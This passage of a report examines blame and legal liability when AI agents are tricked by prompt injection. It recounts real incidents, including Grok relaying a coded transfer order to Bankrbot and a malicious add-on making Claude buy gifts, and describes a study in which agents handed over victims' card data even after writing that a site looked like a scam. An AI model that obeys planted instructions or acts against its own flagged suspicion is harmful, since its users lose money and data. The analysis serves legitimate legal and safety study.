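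They also hope that the rule would make AI companies more careful, but acknowledge that it could slow down smaller ones. Evidence from other accidents is less encouraging. In *Accidental Death and the Rule of Joint and Several Liability*, Carvell, Currie and MacLeod (2009) studied American death certificates from 1981 to 2004, excluding car accidents and illegal drug overdoses. Accidental deaths fell after states restricted joint and several liability, which suggests that people and companies took more care when they could no longer rely on a richer defendant to pay. An earlier study by Rubin and Shepherd had found no significant effect, but Carvell and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to how overdoses were treated.

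Carvell and colleagues' theoretical model shows why the result might not carry over to AI. Sometimes either party could have prevented the harm alone, as when a building contractor and a subcontractor could each have caught the same fault. The data-loss case is similar, because the shop would probably have kept its data if the restaurant owner had mentioned it or the AI had asked before deleting anything. Under several liability, each would pay for only part of a loss that either could have prevented entirely. In the model, restricting joint and several liability then gives both parties too little reason to be careful. But the researchers also find that neither rule is ideal in general, and that theory alone can't predict which leads to fewer accidents.

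The proposal would do little for the user in the invoice case. The user is also the victim, so the court would deduct any blame shifted to the user from the $2,000. In a state with contributory negligence, a user found even slightly at fault could lose the whole amount. The proposal also wouldn't cover the thief, the party least likely to pay, because it applies only to careless parties and the thief acted on purpose. It would matter mainly if the deployer and the developer were separate companies and one of them had gone bankrupt.

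Judges could more directly address the shift of blame from the AI to the victim by telling jurors to treat the AI's actions as its deployer's, much as the Pennsylvania court treated the employee's fault as the employer's. Nguyen and colleagues did not test such an instruction. They told jurors that the AI could not be at fault, but did not tell them who should be held responsible for its actions.

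## Attacker, agent, user and company: predictions and real incidents

Criminals have already turned AI tools against the people and companies that use them. These incidents involve real losses, unlike the experiments, but nobody surveyed the public about who was to blame. Most of the statements on record come from companies, officials and victims, many of whom had a stake in who was blamed.

### A theft through two chatbots

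In May 2026, an attacker used prompt injection to make two AI systems on the social network X give away cryptocurrency tokens worth $150,000 to $200,000, according to *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026), an entry in the OECD's public log of AI incidents. The systems were Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, and Bankrbot, a trading bot that accepted commands in posts on X. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556*, the attacker asked Grok to translate a coded message and pass the translation to Bankrbot. The translation was an order to transfer the tokens, and Bankrbot carried it out.

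Nobody in this incident was in the position of the user in the invoice case. Bankr, the company behind the bot, automatically created a wallet for every X account that interacted with it, including Grok's. According to CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet*, Bankr's founder, who goes by 0xDeployer, said that whoever controlled the X account controlled the wallet, and that the staff of Bankr and xAI did not. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* reports that the founder also said the wallet had no administrator at xAI. Even if all this is true, Bankr decided what kind of post could empty the wallet it had created. After the theft, it brought back stricter safeguards and stopped acting on replies, according to TodayOnChain, so it evidently had some means of preventing the attack.

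The founder said that 80% of the money had come back and that Bankr would discuss the rest with the token's holders. A group of holders disputed this account, saying the attacker offered to return the money only after they had obtained the attacker's personal details. Later that month, an attacker got into 14 Bankr wallets, and the company promised to reimburse "any and all lost funds", as quoted in MetaTrader's *Crypto AI Platform Bankr Locks Down System*.

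### A customer, an AI company and a bank

A smaller case from June 2026 looks more like the invoice case, although those involved disagree about its cause. Jason Weitzman of Martinez, California, was using Anthropic's Claude to build software when his bank, Chase, alerted him to gift purchases in euros. Two had gone through, totaling about $315, and more charges followed. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *Martinez man says his AI was hacked as fraudulent charges racked up* (2026), Weitzman, a former information security director, traced them to an add-on containing instructions for Claude to buy gifts with the payment details stored on his computer.

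Anthropic said that the charges appeared to come from a compromise of his device, "not the Claude app itself". Both explanations could be correct, since a malicious add-on compromises the computer it is on and can also feed instructions to an agent. But the explanation people hear will probably affect whether they look for the owner's mistake or ask why Claude obeyed the add-on.

Chase refused Weitzman's claim, citing a Claude receipt as proof that he had authorised the charges. It also noted that the transaction came from his known internet address. This evidence can't show whether a customer or a tricked agent made a purchase, because an agent working on the customer's own computer could leave the same receipt and address. The bank said it had asked Weitzman for evidence of hacking and he gave none, but he said it never asked.

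He contacted Anthropic about two dozen times by his own estimate, and the company banned his account. It refunded him and restored his access after the television station stepped in. The dispute was about whether the customer, the AI company or the bank should bear the loss, and hardly concerned the thief.

### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, hackers stole $6.34 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. Gulf News' *How fake job interviews helped hackers steal $6.34 billion from Binance* summarises the company's own investigation. In June, an engineer downloaded a tampered programming tool. Binance removed the malware, but the hackers had already learned about his colleagues. In September, they offered another engineer an interview at a company that didn't exist, and he downloaded a test exercise containing malware. On 20 October, they used the access this gave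 them, together with one of Binance's internal AI tools, to take control of software used by two more engineers.

This account doesn't mention planted text. The hackers may have given the AI tool orders through an account they had already taken over. If so, the tool would have had even less reason for suspicion than the agent in the invoice case. Ori Segal, who runs a cybersecurity company, told The Jerusalem Post that the only new element was that the victim had AI. No other step required AI, according to the newspaper's article *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*.

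The FBI and the Secret Service blamed the theft from Binance on TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*). North Korea denied responsibility. Binance first traced the theft to one engineer's laptop and later reported further points of entry. It also apologised, writing that "this should not have happened" (Constantin, 2026, *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*).

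Others focused on people with much less control. Landymore's (2026) headline, *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*, blames the staff for letting AI write their software. But the article describes one employee who tried to install an AI coding tool and got malware instead, which Binance detected. The hackers got in through the fake job interview. This is close to what Elish describes, because the headline attributes the failure of a whole company's security to an employee's mistake.

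Customers also got some of the blame. The day after the theft, Kathryn Westmore of UK Finance, a banking trade body, said the security of users' own devices would have played a part in whether the hackers targeted their wallets (Radcliffe, *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*). Four days later, Binance traced the theft to its own engineers' computers.

Binance had replaced 98% of the stolen assets from its own funds by early November and promised to cover all customer losses. About $2.85 billion of the stolen money was frozen. But Binance was the victim, the AI tool's user and apparently also its deployer, so its decision to cover the losses doesn't show how people would divide blame between a user and a separate AI company.

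Segal also pointed out that blaming employees gives them a reason to hide mistakes. Someone who suspects that a job interview infected a work laptop would have to admit to the job search to report it. He did not claim that anyone at Binance had kept quiet for this reason. He recommended that companies promise in advance not to punish people who report such mistakes.

### Planted pages without a known victim

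The evidence is weaker for the fraudulent payments that the OECD logged in July 2026. The OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* attributes financial losses to two campaigns found by the security company Zscaler. An AI system wrote the summary, and Zscaler's findings don't support its claim of losses. The websites in Zscaler's report are real, and the cryptocurrency address on one of them had received money. But those payments were larger than the amount the page asked for, so Zscaler suspects they came from earlier attacks.

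To test whether the pages could work, Zscaler built an agent with payment tools and no spending limit, and ran it with 26 language models, using no real money. The first page falsely offered a programming tool for a $3 licence fee, which four of the models paid. The page also showed the fee to human visitors, so a person could have fallen for it too.

The second campaign imitated a cryptocurrency service and told AI systems to recommend the fake site as genuine. No model accepted the fake when Zscaler also supplied the official site. Without the official site, one model accepted the fake when it also had other web sources, and another accepted it when it had only the fake page. Similarly, an agent in the invoice case could check the attacker's page against the supplier's earlier bank details if it had them. If the deployer could easily have provided those details, people have more reason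 to blame the deployer for leaving them out.

### An agent that suspected a scam

A tricked agent seems less blameworthy if it had no idea that anything was wrong, but some agents write down their suspicions and go ahead anyway. In *I Strongly Suspect This Website Is a Scam*, Roy, Halder and colleagues (2026) built a test called Scammer4U, with 91 fraudulent websites that they made themselves. They gave agents a social security number, payment card and password, and recorded what the agents handed over. These details belonged to an invented person, so no real person lost anything.

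The agents ran on four small or older models. In some sessions they received no advice about privacy. In the sessions with the strictest instructions, they had to stop and consider whether the site was safe before submitting anything. The table shows how often critical data reached the attacker.

| Model | No advice | Strictest instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54.5% | 24.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 61.0% | 36.1% |
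| Gemini 3 Flash | 93.1% | 60.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 82.3% | 77.4% |
| All four | 72.7% | 49.4% |

The newest models would probably do better, given the test results OpenAI and Anthropic have reported. But differences between models matter for blame. The same instructions more than halved one model's failures and hardly affected another's, so a deployer that chose the weaker model could have prevented some thefts by choosing the other.

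Under the strictest instructions, agents still gave up critical data in 35.9% of the sessions in which they had flagged a site as suspicious. The rate for all sessions was 49.4%, so suspicious agents did hold back more often. Roy and colleagues conclude that an agent's written reasoning can accompany its actions without controlling them.

If an agent's log calls a website a scam and people treat that written suspicion as knowledge, they should blame the agent much more. Stuart and Kneer's participants thought it wrong for the robot Jarvis to pollute the groundwater only when it knew about the pollution. But Lima and colleagues found that when an AI's explanation revealed open discrimination, people blamed its developers and users more, but did not blame the AI more. By analogy, such a log might mainly increase blame for the company that let the agent continue.

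The timing of an agent's suspicion should also matter. One agent, running on Llama 4 Scout, submitted the social security number and card details and then wrote that it strongly suspected a scam. This later suspicion doesn't show that the agent foresaw the harm, although an angry customer reading the log may not notice the difference.

It also matters whom the agent tells. If it tells the user what it suspects and waits, the user has received a specific warning and takes on much of the responsibility for what happens next. The user learns nothing if the agent only records its suspicion in a log that nobody reads before the payment.

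### The invoice case, one fact at a time

None of the experiments described so far includes a tricked agent together with its attacker, user and maker, so the table's predictions are inferences. The first row gives the expected level of blame in the simplest version of the case. Each later row shows how one change to that case would raise or lower the blame, assuming that people rate each party on a separate scale.

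| Version | Attacker | Agent | User | Companies | How direct the evidence is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user never saw the payment | Highest | Middling, with wide disagreement | Low | High if they left out an obvious safeguard | Fairly direct: stories about AI and stolen money, but nobody tricks the AI |
| The user approved it | Same | Lower | Higher | Slightly lower | Moderate: shared control of cars, where the victim is usually someone else |
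| The user ignored a specific warning | Same | Probably lower | Much higher | Probably lower | Moderate: a careless victim and an attacker, but no AI |
| People learn that the companies knew of the flaw | Same | Little change | Probably lower | Higher | Fairly direct for the companies, weak for the user |
| Nobody finds the attacker | Same, but less prominent | Unclear | Probably higher | Probably higher | Weak: mostly studies of how stories present victims and offenders |

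In Carro and Lagnado's bank story, Henry's blame for ordering the crime was rated at about 90 out of 100, regardless of who else was listed. This suggests that the attacker's blame stays the same when others could also be blamed.

**The user never saw the payment.** People held a nurse much less responsible when the nurse had no control over a hospital's AI, and Henry was rated between 28 and 50 when he had asked only for money. Zhai and colleagues' results for the owners of driverless cars suggest that the user would still get some blame for choosing to rely on an agent. The developer in Carro and Lagnado's story was rated about 80, but it had been careless or had ignored a danger, so a careful company should get less blame.

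The details of the task could change these predictions. RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a commentary from a British security think tank, describes a hypothetical small business whose agent pays routine invoices below £1,000. A fraudster emails an invoice with hidden text that tells the agent to use new bank details. If the agent had paid this supplier before, it could have noticed the change, unlike the agent in the original invoice case. People would have more reason to blame the agent and its deployer. The owner had also limited the agent to small, routine payments, which looks more careful than giving it access to the whole bank account.

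**The user approved it.** Awad and colleagues found that when a human and a machine shared control of a car and both made a mistake, participants blamed the human more, by 3 to 17 points, and blamed the machine less than when it drove alone. Lima and colleagues found that people blamed manufacturers more for fully autonomous machines than for supervised ones, so a user's approval should slightly reduce the blame on the companies. They would still get some, since participants in Copp and colleagues' study held the car company partly responsible even when it had required the driver's constant attention.

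These predictions assume that the screen gave the user some sign that the account was wrong.

**The user ignored a specific warning.** Nearly 80% of Ul Haque and colleagues' participants agreed Bob should blame himself for leaving two-factor authentication off, while far fewer thought he should blame his employer or email provider. But more of Peck and colleagues' participants expected Bob to blame Google than himself. A user who ignored a warning may therefore complain about the deployer while other people mostly blame the user.

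Bob ignored general advice eight days before the break-in. A warning such as "this account doesn't match the supplier's earlier invoices" would appear at the moment of payment and identify the exact problem, so ignoring it should look worse. A company that can detect the problem could also refuse the payment, which is a possible reason to blame the company. However, most of Peck and colleagues' participants thought Google was right to leave the choice of protection to Bob, so many people may accept that a user should be free to overrule a warning.

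**The companies knew of the flaw.** Any large AI company in late 2026 knows that prompt injection sometimes works, so cases differ mainly in whether the public hears about it. Stuart and Kneer's participants judged a company much more harshly for pollution when it knew its fertilizer would cause it. But in Carro and Lagnado's experiments, the developer got about as much blame for testing too little as for ignoring its own test results, which suggests that ignorance does little to excuse a company that should have checked.

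Adding the developer to the story hardly changed the AI's rating, but it seemed to lower Henry's if he had asked only for money. These studies give no basis for predicting whether the deployer or the developer would get more of the blame if they are separate companies.

**If nobody finds the attacker**, reports will tend to focus on the user and the companies, because journalists have less to write about an unknown thief. Niemi and Young found that people blamed a victim less when a story's wording focused on the perpetrator, so these reports would probably lead readers to blame the user more. Nataraj-Hansen and Richards's account of fraud also predicts more blame for the user when the thief goes unpunished, although a refund would reduce it.

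The companies could be blamed for a different reason. Stuart and Kneer suspect, on weak evidence, that people who see real harm look for a human who can answer for it. With the thief out of reach, the companies would be the obvious candidates.

Weitzman's case is consistent with people overlooking an unknown thief, since the argument was between him, Anthropic and Chase. The Binance theft is a partial counterexample, because some people still blamed employees and customers even though officials named an attacker within days.

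### Excusing the agent and condemning the act

How much people will blame the agent is the hardest thing to predict, because two well-supported findings conflict. Phillips and Shaw found that people blamed the starving workers less when the government had planned the attack. This suggests people will partly excuse the agent because the thief planned the theft. Carro and Lagnado found that people blamed an AI that chose to rob a bank more than they blamed the man who had asked it for money, which suggests people will condemn the agent for sending the $2,000 to a thief.

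The findings may be compatible. Participants in the famine studies did not forgive the workers, whose average rating fell by only about one point. People could likewise blame the agent heavily at first, then less when they hear about the attacker. The agent would still get more blame than the user, but less than if it had gone rogue.

Being tricked may reduce the agent's blame less than it reduced the workers'. In Murray and Lombrozo's experiments, manipulation excused nonhumans much less than humans, and it made no clear difference when the manipulated person foresaw a death but didn't intend it. A tricked agent doesn't intend the theft either, and if it flagged the website as a scam, it arguably foresaw the theft.

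An experiment could test the two findings together by varying two facts in the invoice case. In half the stories, a thief plants the false bank details, and in the other half they are sample text that a web designer forgot to delete. In half of each group, the agent writes before paying that the page looks suspicious, and in the rest it notices nothing.

| | Agent noticed nothing | Agent wrote that the page looked suspicious |
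|---|---|---|
| Forgotten sample text | An ordinary error | An error the agent could have avoided |
| Text planted by a thief | A deceived agent | A deceived agent that had seen the danger |

If the thief's intention excuses the agent, people should blame the agent less in the bottom row. If knowledge matters most, they should blame it more in the right-hand column. The most informative result would be if the thief's plan reduced blame for the agent in the left-hand column but not in the right. That would show that people forgive an agent for being fooled only if it saw no reason to stop.

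## Who is liable under current law

The user in the invoice case can recover the $2,000 only from someone with a legal duty to pay it, however people divide the blame. Shapira and colleagues point out that no established legal doctrine covers the failures of autonomous agents, so the user's lawyer would have to argue from older rules about negligence, defective products and payments.

### The thief and the unpaid supplier

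The attacker took the money by fraud and owes all of it back. A claim against the attacker is the easiest to win but usually the least useful, because the user has to find the attacker first. Paying the attacker doesn't normally settle the supplier's invoice, so the user may have to pay the $2,000 a second time and then seek compensation from the companies or the bank.

### When a crime excuses an earlier mistake

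To win a negligence claim against the deployer, the user would have to show that the deployer owed them a duty of care, breached it and thereby caused the loss. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) traces the British version of this duty to the 1932 case *Donoghue v Stevenson*, under which people must take reasonable care to avoid acts or omissions that could foreseeably injure those closely affected by them. If a company's software spends its customers' money, those customers are closely affected by the software's mistakes. The clearest breach would be letting the agent pay an unfamiliar account without asking anyone.

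The deployer would reply that the thief caused the loss. Lawyers call a later event a superseding cause if it relieves an earlier wrongdoer of responsibility, and a deliberate crime is a natural candidate. But a crime may not relieve the earlier wrongdoer if they should have foreseen it, particularly if the duty they breached was meant to prevent that kind of crime. A hotel that gives a room key to anyone who asks would struggle to defend itself by blaming the burglar who used the key. Participants in Lagnado and Channon's experiment seem to have reasoned similarly, since they did not excuse the ambulance centre even though the wife had meant to kill her husband.

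*Hacked Autonomous Vehicles*, a report from the American research institute RAND (Winkelman, Buenaventura and colleagues, 2019), analyses a similar set of parties to determine who would be liable if criminals took over self-driving cars. In one scenario, a hacker disables a car and demands a ransom from its owner. In another, a hacker steers a military officer's car into a jet. The researchers concluded that the makers of the cars, parts and software could be liable for the results of such crimes, and that much would depend on whether anyone was known to have exploited the same weakness before.

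A deployer in late 2026 would struggle to call prompt injection unforeseeable, since AI companies publish their own models' failure rates. But foreseeing a crime is not enough to make a company liable. Winkelman and colleagues expect courts to weigh the risk against the cost of less vulnerable technology. The deployer could have cheaply added a confirmation step for payments, whereas it could not have bought a language model that is certain to ignore planted text. The user therefore has a stronger case against the deployer for omitting payment controls than for using a model that could be tricked.

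The comparison with cars is imperfect because a car hacker breaks into something, while the attacker in the invoice case only had to publish a web page. A deployer might argue that nobody breached its security and that the agent only read a web page. People who think of security as keeping intruders out may find this argument reasonable, but the customer loses the same amount of money whether or not anyone broke in.

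*Operational Agency* (2026) applies superseding cause to AI. It argues that if a developer builds a high-risk system, the harm the system does is the risk the developer created, so that harm can't break the chain of liability. A malicious prompt from the user can break the chain, but the developer may still share liability for making a tool that was so easy to exploit. In the invoice case, the malicious text came from an outsider and the user was innocent, which should make a court less willing to release the developer from liability.

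According to the same work, if a developer's design prevents the user from observing what an agent does, the user's failure to intervene is a foreseeable result of that design and can't excuse the developer. This argument would help a user who never saw the payment, but it is a scholarly proposal that courts may or may not adopt. Participants in the hospital experiment made a similar allowance for the nurse who had no control.

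A less intuitive obstacle is that American and English courts are often reluctant to award damages in negligence when the claimant has lost only money, without any injury or property damage. If the hacked car hits a jet, the jet's owner can claim for property damage. The user in the invoice case has lost only money, and may have to rely on their contract with the deployer, who wrote its terms.

### What the user should have foreseen

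The deployer could also argue that the user was careless. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* discusses users whose agents harm other people, but its reasoning also applies when the user is the one harmed. It points out that an agent may make hundreds of decisions after a single request, and users can foresee only some of them. Someone who tells an agent to send an email can foresee that it will open the mail program, write a message and send it. Similarly, someone who tells an agent to pay an invoice can foresee that it will look up bank details and transfer money, but obeying a stranger's instructions is not part of that task.

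That defence will weaken as the public learns about prompt injection. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* predicts that users' liability will grow as the dangers of agents become better known, and suggests that a professional user might be judged by what is normal in the industry. An accountant who lets an agent pay clients' bills unchecked would then be in a worse position than a private person who lets one pay a plumber. In the few American states where any carelessness by the victim defeats a claim, this could decide the case.

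*Acting with AI* (2026) considers a related dispute in which a user asks an agent for help with networking at Davos, and the agent contacts people, negotiates and agrees to pay for a sponsorship. Under the paper's proposed approach, the user would be liable for the agent's actions only if the user controlled its methods or knowingly approved them, and a general request for meetings should not authorise a five-figure commitment. If the agent could make such commitments without a spending cap or confirmation step, the developer, the deployer or the company that supplied the tool may be liable instead.

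The user in the invoice case gave a narrower instruction, and the agent paid the amount the user had approved, but to the wrong recipient. A court following *Acting with AI* would look at the original request, the agent's log, any approval and the on-screen warnings, and ask whether the user had a meaningful chance to check the payment. Under this approach, a confirmation screen that showed only an unfamiliar account number would protect the deployer less than one that showed a mismatch with earlier invoices.

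Shapira and colleagues mention unjust enrichment as another basis for liability, under which a court can make a company give up profits it earned unfairly at other people's expense. It fits the invoice case poorly because the thief has the money and the deployer earned at most a subscription fee.

### Europe's new rules on defective products

Product liability doesn't require proof that a company was careless, only that its product was defective and caused the damage. The European Union has just rewritten its rules. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces a directive from 1985 and applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. (A correction in the Official Journal of the European Union, *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026), moved the start forward by a day.)

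The new directive treats software as a product, whether it runs on a customer's computer or in the cloud, and treats a company that provides an AI system as a manufacturer. In the invoice case, the deployer would be the manufacturer of the agent, and the developer would probably be the manufacturer of a component, the language model. If both are liable, the user can claim the full amount from either. The developer can avoid liability by proving that the defect came from the deployer's design or instructions, so it would probably argue that the deployer chose to let the agent pay without asking.

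A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect, or that the law requires. A cybersecurity weakness can make a product defective, and a warning is not enough to make an otherwise defective product safe. This test is hard to apply to prompt injection. The deployer could argue that nobody is entitled to expect a language model to resist every attack, since none is known to do so. The user could answer that the product is a payment service, and that people are entitled to expect a payment service to check before sending money to a new account. Showing that a competitor sells a safer agent would not be enough to prove a defect.

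The directive is much clearer about how the thief's act affects the company's liability, which stays the same if a defect and a third party's act together cause the damage. The European Parliament and Council give the example of a third party who exploits a cybersecurity vulnerability. A European court that found the agent defective would therefore not have to decide whether the crime was a superseding cause.

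The user's own fault can still reduce or eliminate the compensation, for example if the user failed to install a security update that would have prevented the damage. But a manufacturer must allow for foreseeable human weaknesses, including lapses of concentration. If the user approves a payment to the thief's account without reading the screen, the deployer could argue that the user was at fault. The user could respond that people who approve dozens of payments stop reading, and that a safe design would take this into account. A court could accept both arguments, finding the product defective but reducing the compensation.

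Other provisions help users prove their claims. A user with a plausible claim can ask the court to make the company disclose its evidence, which might include the agent's log and the company's test results. This matters because the attacker may have deleted the planted text by the time anyone looks for it. If technical complexity still makes the defect excessively difficult to prove, the user only has to show that a defect is likely, without explaining how the AI works, and the company then has to prove otherwise.

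Companies can defend themselves by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That defence is unlikely to succeed when developers measure the weakness and publish the results.

### Why the directive probably doesn't cover the $2,000

The user in the invoice case would still probably get nothing under the directive. It covers death, injury, damage to property and the destruction of data, but not financial loss on its own. The thief moved the user's money to another account, which is a financial loss rather than damage to property. The table applies the same rules to other things a tricked agent might do.

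| What the tricked agent does | Does the directive cover the loss? |
|---|---|
| Pays $2,000 to a thief | Probably not, because the loss is purely financial |
| Deletes family photos that exist nowhere else | Yes |
| Deletes photos that the user can download again for free | Probably not, because there is no material loss |
| Deletes a shop's order records | No, because the data is for professional use |
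| Sends private messages to a stranger | Not by itself, though data protection law may apply |
| Turns off the heating in winter, so that pipes burst and flood a home | Yes |

"Yes" in the table assumes that the agent was defective and that the defect caused the damage. The pattern would seem odd to a victim, since most people would consider a stolen $2,000 at least as serious as lost photos. It reflects the purpose of product liability, which developed to deal with products that hurt people or broke things. The European Parliament and Council did not change other kinds of claim, so a European user could still sue under national contract or negligence law.

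The new rules also exclude agents already on the market before 9 December 2026. These remain under the 1985 rules, which left it unclear whether software was a product. But if a company substantially modifies an agent through an update, the modified version counts as a new product. An update that let a browsing agent make payments might qualify if it created a danger the company had not considered in its original risk assessment.

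Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, but only about a third had published draft bills by June, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Northern Ireland is outside the EU but has the same deadline, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*. A directive doesn't normally give one private party a claim against another until a country has passed its own law, so a user in a country that misses the deadline may have to rely on the old rules until that law is in force.

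### What California and Colorado changed

The United States has no equivalent federal law, so most product claims depend on state law. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026), which summarises an analysis by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, says users could argue that an agent had a defective design or inadequate safeguards, or that its developer failed to warn them of its limits. Florida's attorney general has made this kind of argument against OpenAI.

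The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), in force since January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) explains the concern behind the bill, which is that learning systems can behave in ways nobody foresaw and courts may struggle to apply rules that depend on foresight and blameworthy conduct.

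Few companies seem to have tried the defence that an AI is responsible for its own actions. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) found no example of a defendant who had won with it. It describes a Canadian case in which Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay $812.02 in damages and fees.

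Business groups worried that the California bill would stop defendants from presenting any evidence about an AI system, including its role in causing the harm, whether the harm was foreseeable, and whether others were at fault. The final law expressly allows such evidence. In the invoice case, the deployer could not argue that the agent had acted on its own, but it could still argue that a thief had deceived the agent or that the user should have noticed. The law would also prevent a user from using the agent's autonomy as a defense if the agent had given away someone else's money.

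AB 316 therefore prevents a company from defending itself by blaming its AI, but it doesn't specify who is liable for what the AI did. Jurors who want to blame the agent could still shift its share of the blame to the user, as some mock jurors did in Nguyen and colleagues' study.

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires courts to decide how much of the fault lies with the developer and how much with the deployer when an automated system contributes to unlawful discrimination in areas such as jobs, housing, loans and health care. A developer is liable only if the deployer used the system as the developer intended or had agreed to. The law doesn't cover the invoice case because sending a payment to the wrong account is not a discriminatory decision about anyone's access to a service.

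Colorado's law is still interesting as a model. Nguyen and colleagues would let contracts divide liability between the two companies, but the law voids any clause that shields a developer or deployer from liability for its own part in discrimination. Such clauses matter most when one company is much more powerful than the other. A small deployer that wants access to a leading model may have to accept the developer's terms, even if they make the deployer pay for the developer's mistakes.

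### Did the user authorise the payment?

Suing over $2,000 is rarely worth the trouble, so most users would start with their bank. In the United States, the federal rule Regulation E protects consumers against unauthorised electronic transfers from their accounts. Whether it would protect the user depends on what they authorised.

The bank would say that the user is responsible for how the agent used the account because the user gave it access. Kiplinger's November 2026 article *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* compares an AI agent to someone who borrows a credit card. If the borrower buys the wrong thing, the bank still treats the purchase as authorised. Aaron Painter, who runs the identity company Nametag, told Kiplinger that banks consider customers responsible for an AI's purchases. Chase took a similar position with Jason Weitzman.

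The user would argue that they gave permission to pay the supplier, not a thief. The card comparison is less convincing here, because a borrower who buys the wrong shoes is still trying to do the cardholder's errand, while a tricked agent is following a thief's orders. On the other hand, the bank received a valid instruction from software that the customer had chosen and connected, and it could not see the planted text. Regulation E was written long before AI agents existed, so a court would have to decide whether the payment counts as authorized.

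British users may have a second argument, because banks there must also refund many customers whom fraudsters trick into sending money. That protection assumes the customer was tricked, but in the invoice case the thief tricked the software, and the customer never decided to pay the thief. A user could argue that the agent was acting in the customer's place, so tricking the agent amounts to tricking the customer. If a bank rejected this argument and also treated the payment as authorised, neither protection would apply.

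Some companies may fill the gap voluntarily. Kiplinger reports that American Express is the only credit card provider that covers incorrect purchases by AI. That cover might not help in the invoice case, because a bank transfer to a thief is not a credit card purchase.

AI companies and the websites their agents visit also disagree about what a customer's permission allows. In March 2026, a federal court temporarily barred Perplexity's shopping agent from logging in to customers' Amazon accounts because Amazon had not agreed to it, although the customers had. The case is under appeal. For now, a customer's permission may make the customer liable for an agent's purchases without giving the agent the right to log in to the customer's account on a store's website.

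### What the terms of service can change

A deployer's terms of service can make the user responsible for supervising the agent and for whatever the agent does. Such a clause could limit what the deployer owes under the contract and support an argument that the user was careless.

How far a company can limit its liability by contract depends on where the user lives. The new European directive bars a company from using a contract to limit its liability to an injured person, but only for the kinds of damage the directive covers. For the stolen $2,000, a European user would depend instead on national rules about unfair contracts.

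In the United States, Frankfurt Kurnit's lawyers note that agreements between AI vendors and the businesses that use their tools don't bind consumers, and that courts may be sceptical if a company disclaims responsibility for an agent that it designed or controlled in practice. Consumers are less well protected against terms they accepted themselves. A court might enforce a clear instruction to check each payment, but hesitate to enforce a duty to supervise an agent that paid before the user could see anything, because the user had no way to comply.

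### Should the law follow popular judgment?

Much of this law depends on what ordinary people think. American jurors decide whether a company took reasonable care and what share of the fault belongs to the victim. European judges must consider what safety the public is entitled to expect. This could be a reason for lawmakers to study how people assign blame and write rules to match.

One practical reason for the law to consider public views of blame is that jurors may work around a rule they find unjust. Best and Donohue's figures suggest that real juries did this to keep partly careless victims from getting nothing. People who lose a case are also more likely to accept the result if it follows from ideas of fault that they share. Agents are so new that courts have few precedents to consult, and public expectations are at least evidence of what people thought they were buying.

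Popular judgment of machines is too unstable to base a law on. Small changes to a story can shift the blame, and the driving experiments have produced conflicting results on whether people judge the human or the machine more harshly. A legislator who wanted to follow public opinion could therefore arrive at different rules depending on which experiment they used.

Juries also have tendencies that could hurt the user. Nguyen and colleagues cite research by Valerie Hans, who found that jurors held companies to a higher standard than individuals but were also more suspicious of the people who said they had been hurt. She found no support for the idea that jurors make companies pay because companies are rich. In the invoice case, the higher standard would help the user and the suspicion would hurt, and the two might not cancel out.

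Fixed rules avoid some of these problems. A legislature could make a deployer liable for its agent's actions, as an employer is for an employee's, whatever jurors think of the agent. It could also provide, as the EU has, that a criminal's involvement doesn't reduce the company's liability. But fixed rules can fail to account for real differences between cases. Under a strict version, a deployer that showed the user a precise warning would owe as much as one that showed nothing.

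A sensible approach would be to set a rule for who is liable for the AI's actions and let juries decide how careful the people and companies were. Jurors are familiar with people who ignore warnings and companies that skip precautions, but they have no experience of how much a language model can be at fault, and their answers to that question vary widely.

A rule that holds deployers liable for their agents may be less unpopular than it seems. Nguyen and colleagues cite a study by Lima and colleagues in which people held both developers and users responsible for harm machines caused but expected developers to pay more. People can evidently think a user was careless and still want the company to bear most of the cost. The Tesla verdict also left the company with most of the cost, though mainly because of the punitive damages.

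The deployer can also spread the cost of thefts across all its customers, which a single user can't do. This is a reason to make the deployer pay even if nobody blames it. The argument is weaker for a large attack. Winkelman and colleagues warn that a mass hacking of cars could bankrupt companies and exceed what insurers can cover, and suggest that governments consider acting as a backstop. One piece of planted text could likewise fool thousands of agents built on the same model. If the claims bankrupted the deployer, victims would recover little more from it than from a thief who can't be found.

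## How product design moves blame and prevents harm

A deployer can't stop thieves from planting text on web pages, but it decides what its agent may do after reading a page and what the user sees before a payment goes through. These choices can make theft less likely and can also change whom people blame when it happens anyway, but a choice that does one doesn't always do the other. A cap on payments protects even a user who never looks at the screen. Small print telling users to check everything may protect nobody and still make the user look careless after a theft.

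### What the user sees before saying yes

The most common safeguard is to have the agent ask the user for confirmation before it acts. In the invoice case, the user might see "Pay $2,000 to account 40718832?" The request accurately describes the payment the agent will make, and the user does want to pay $2,000. To catch the theft, the user would have to know the supplier's real account number, or at least know that the agent had copied this one from a page nobody had checked.

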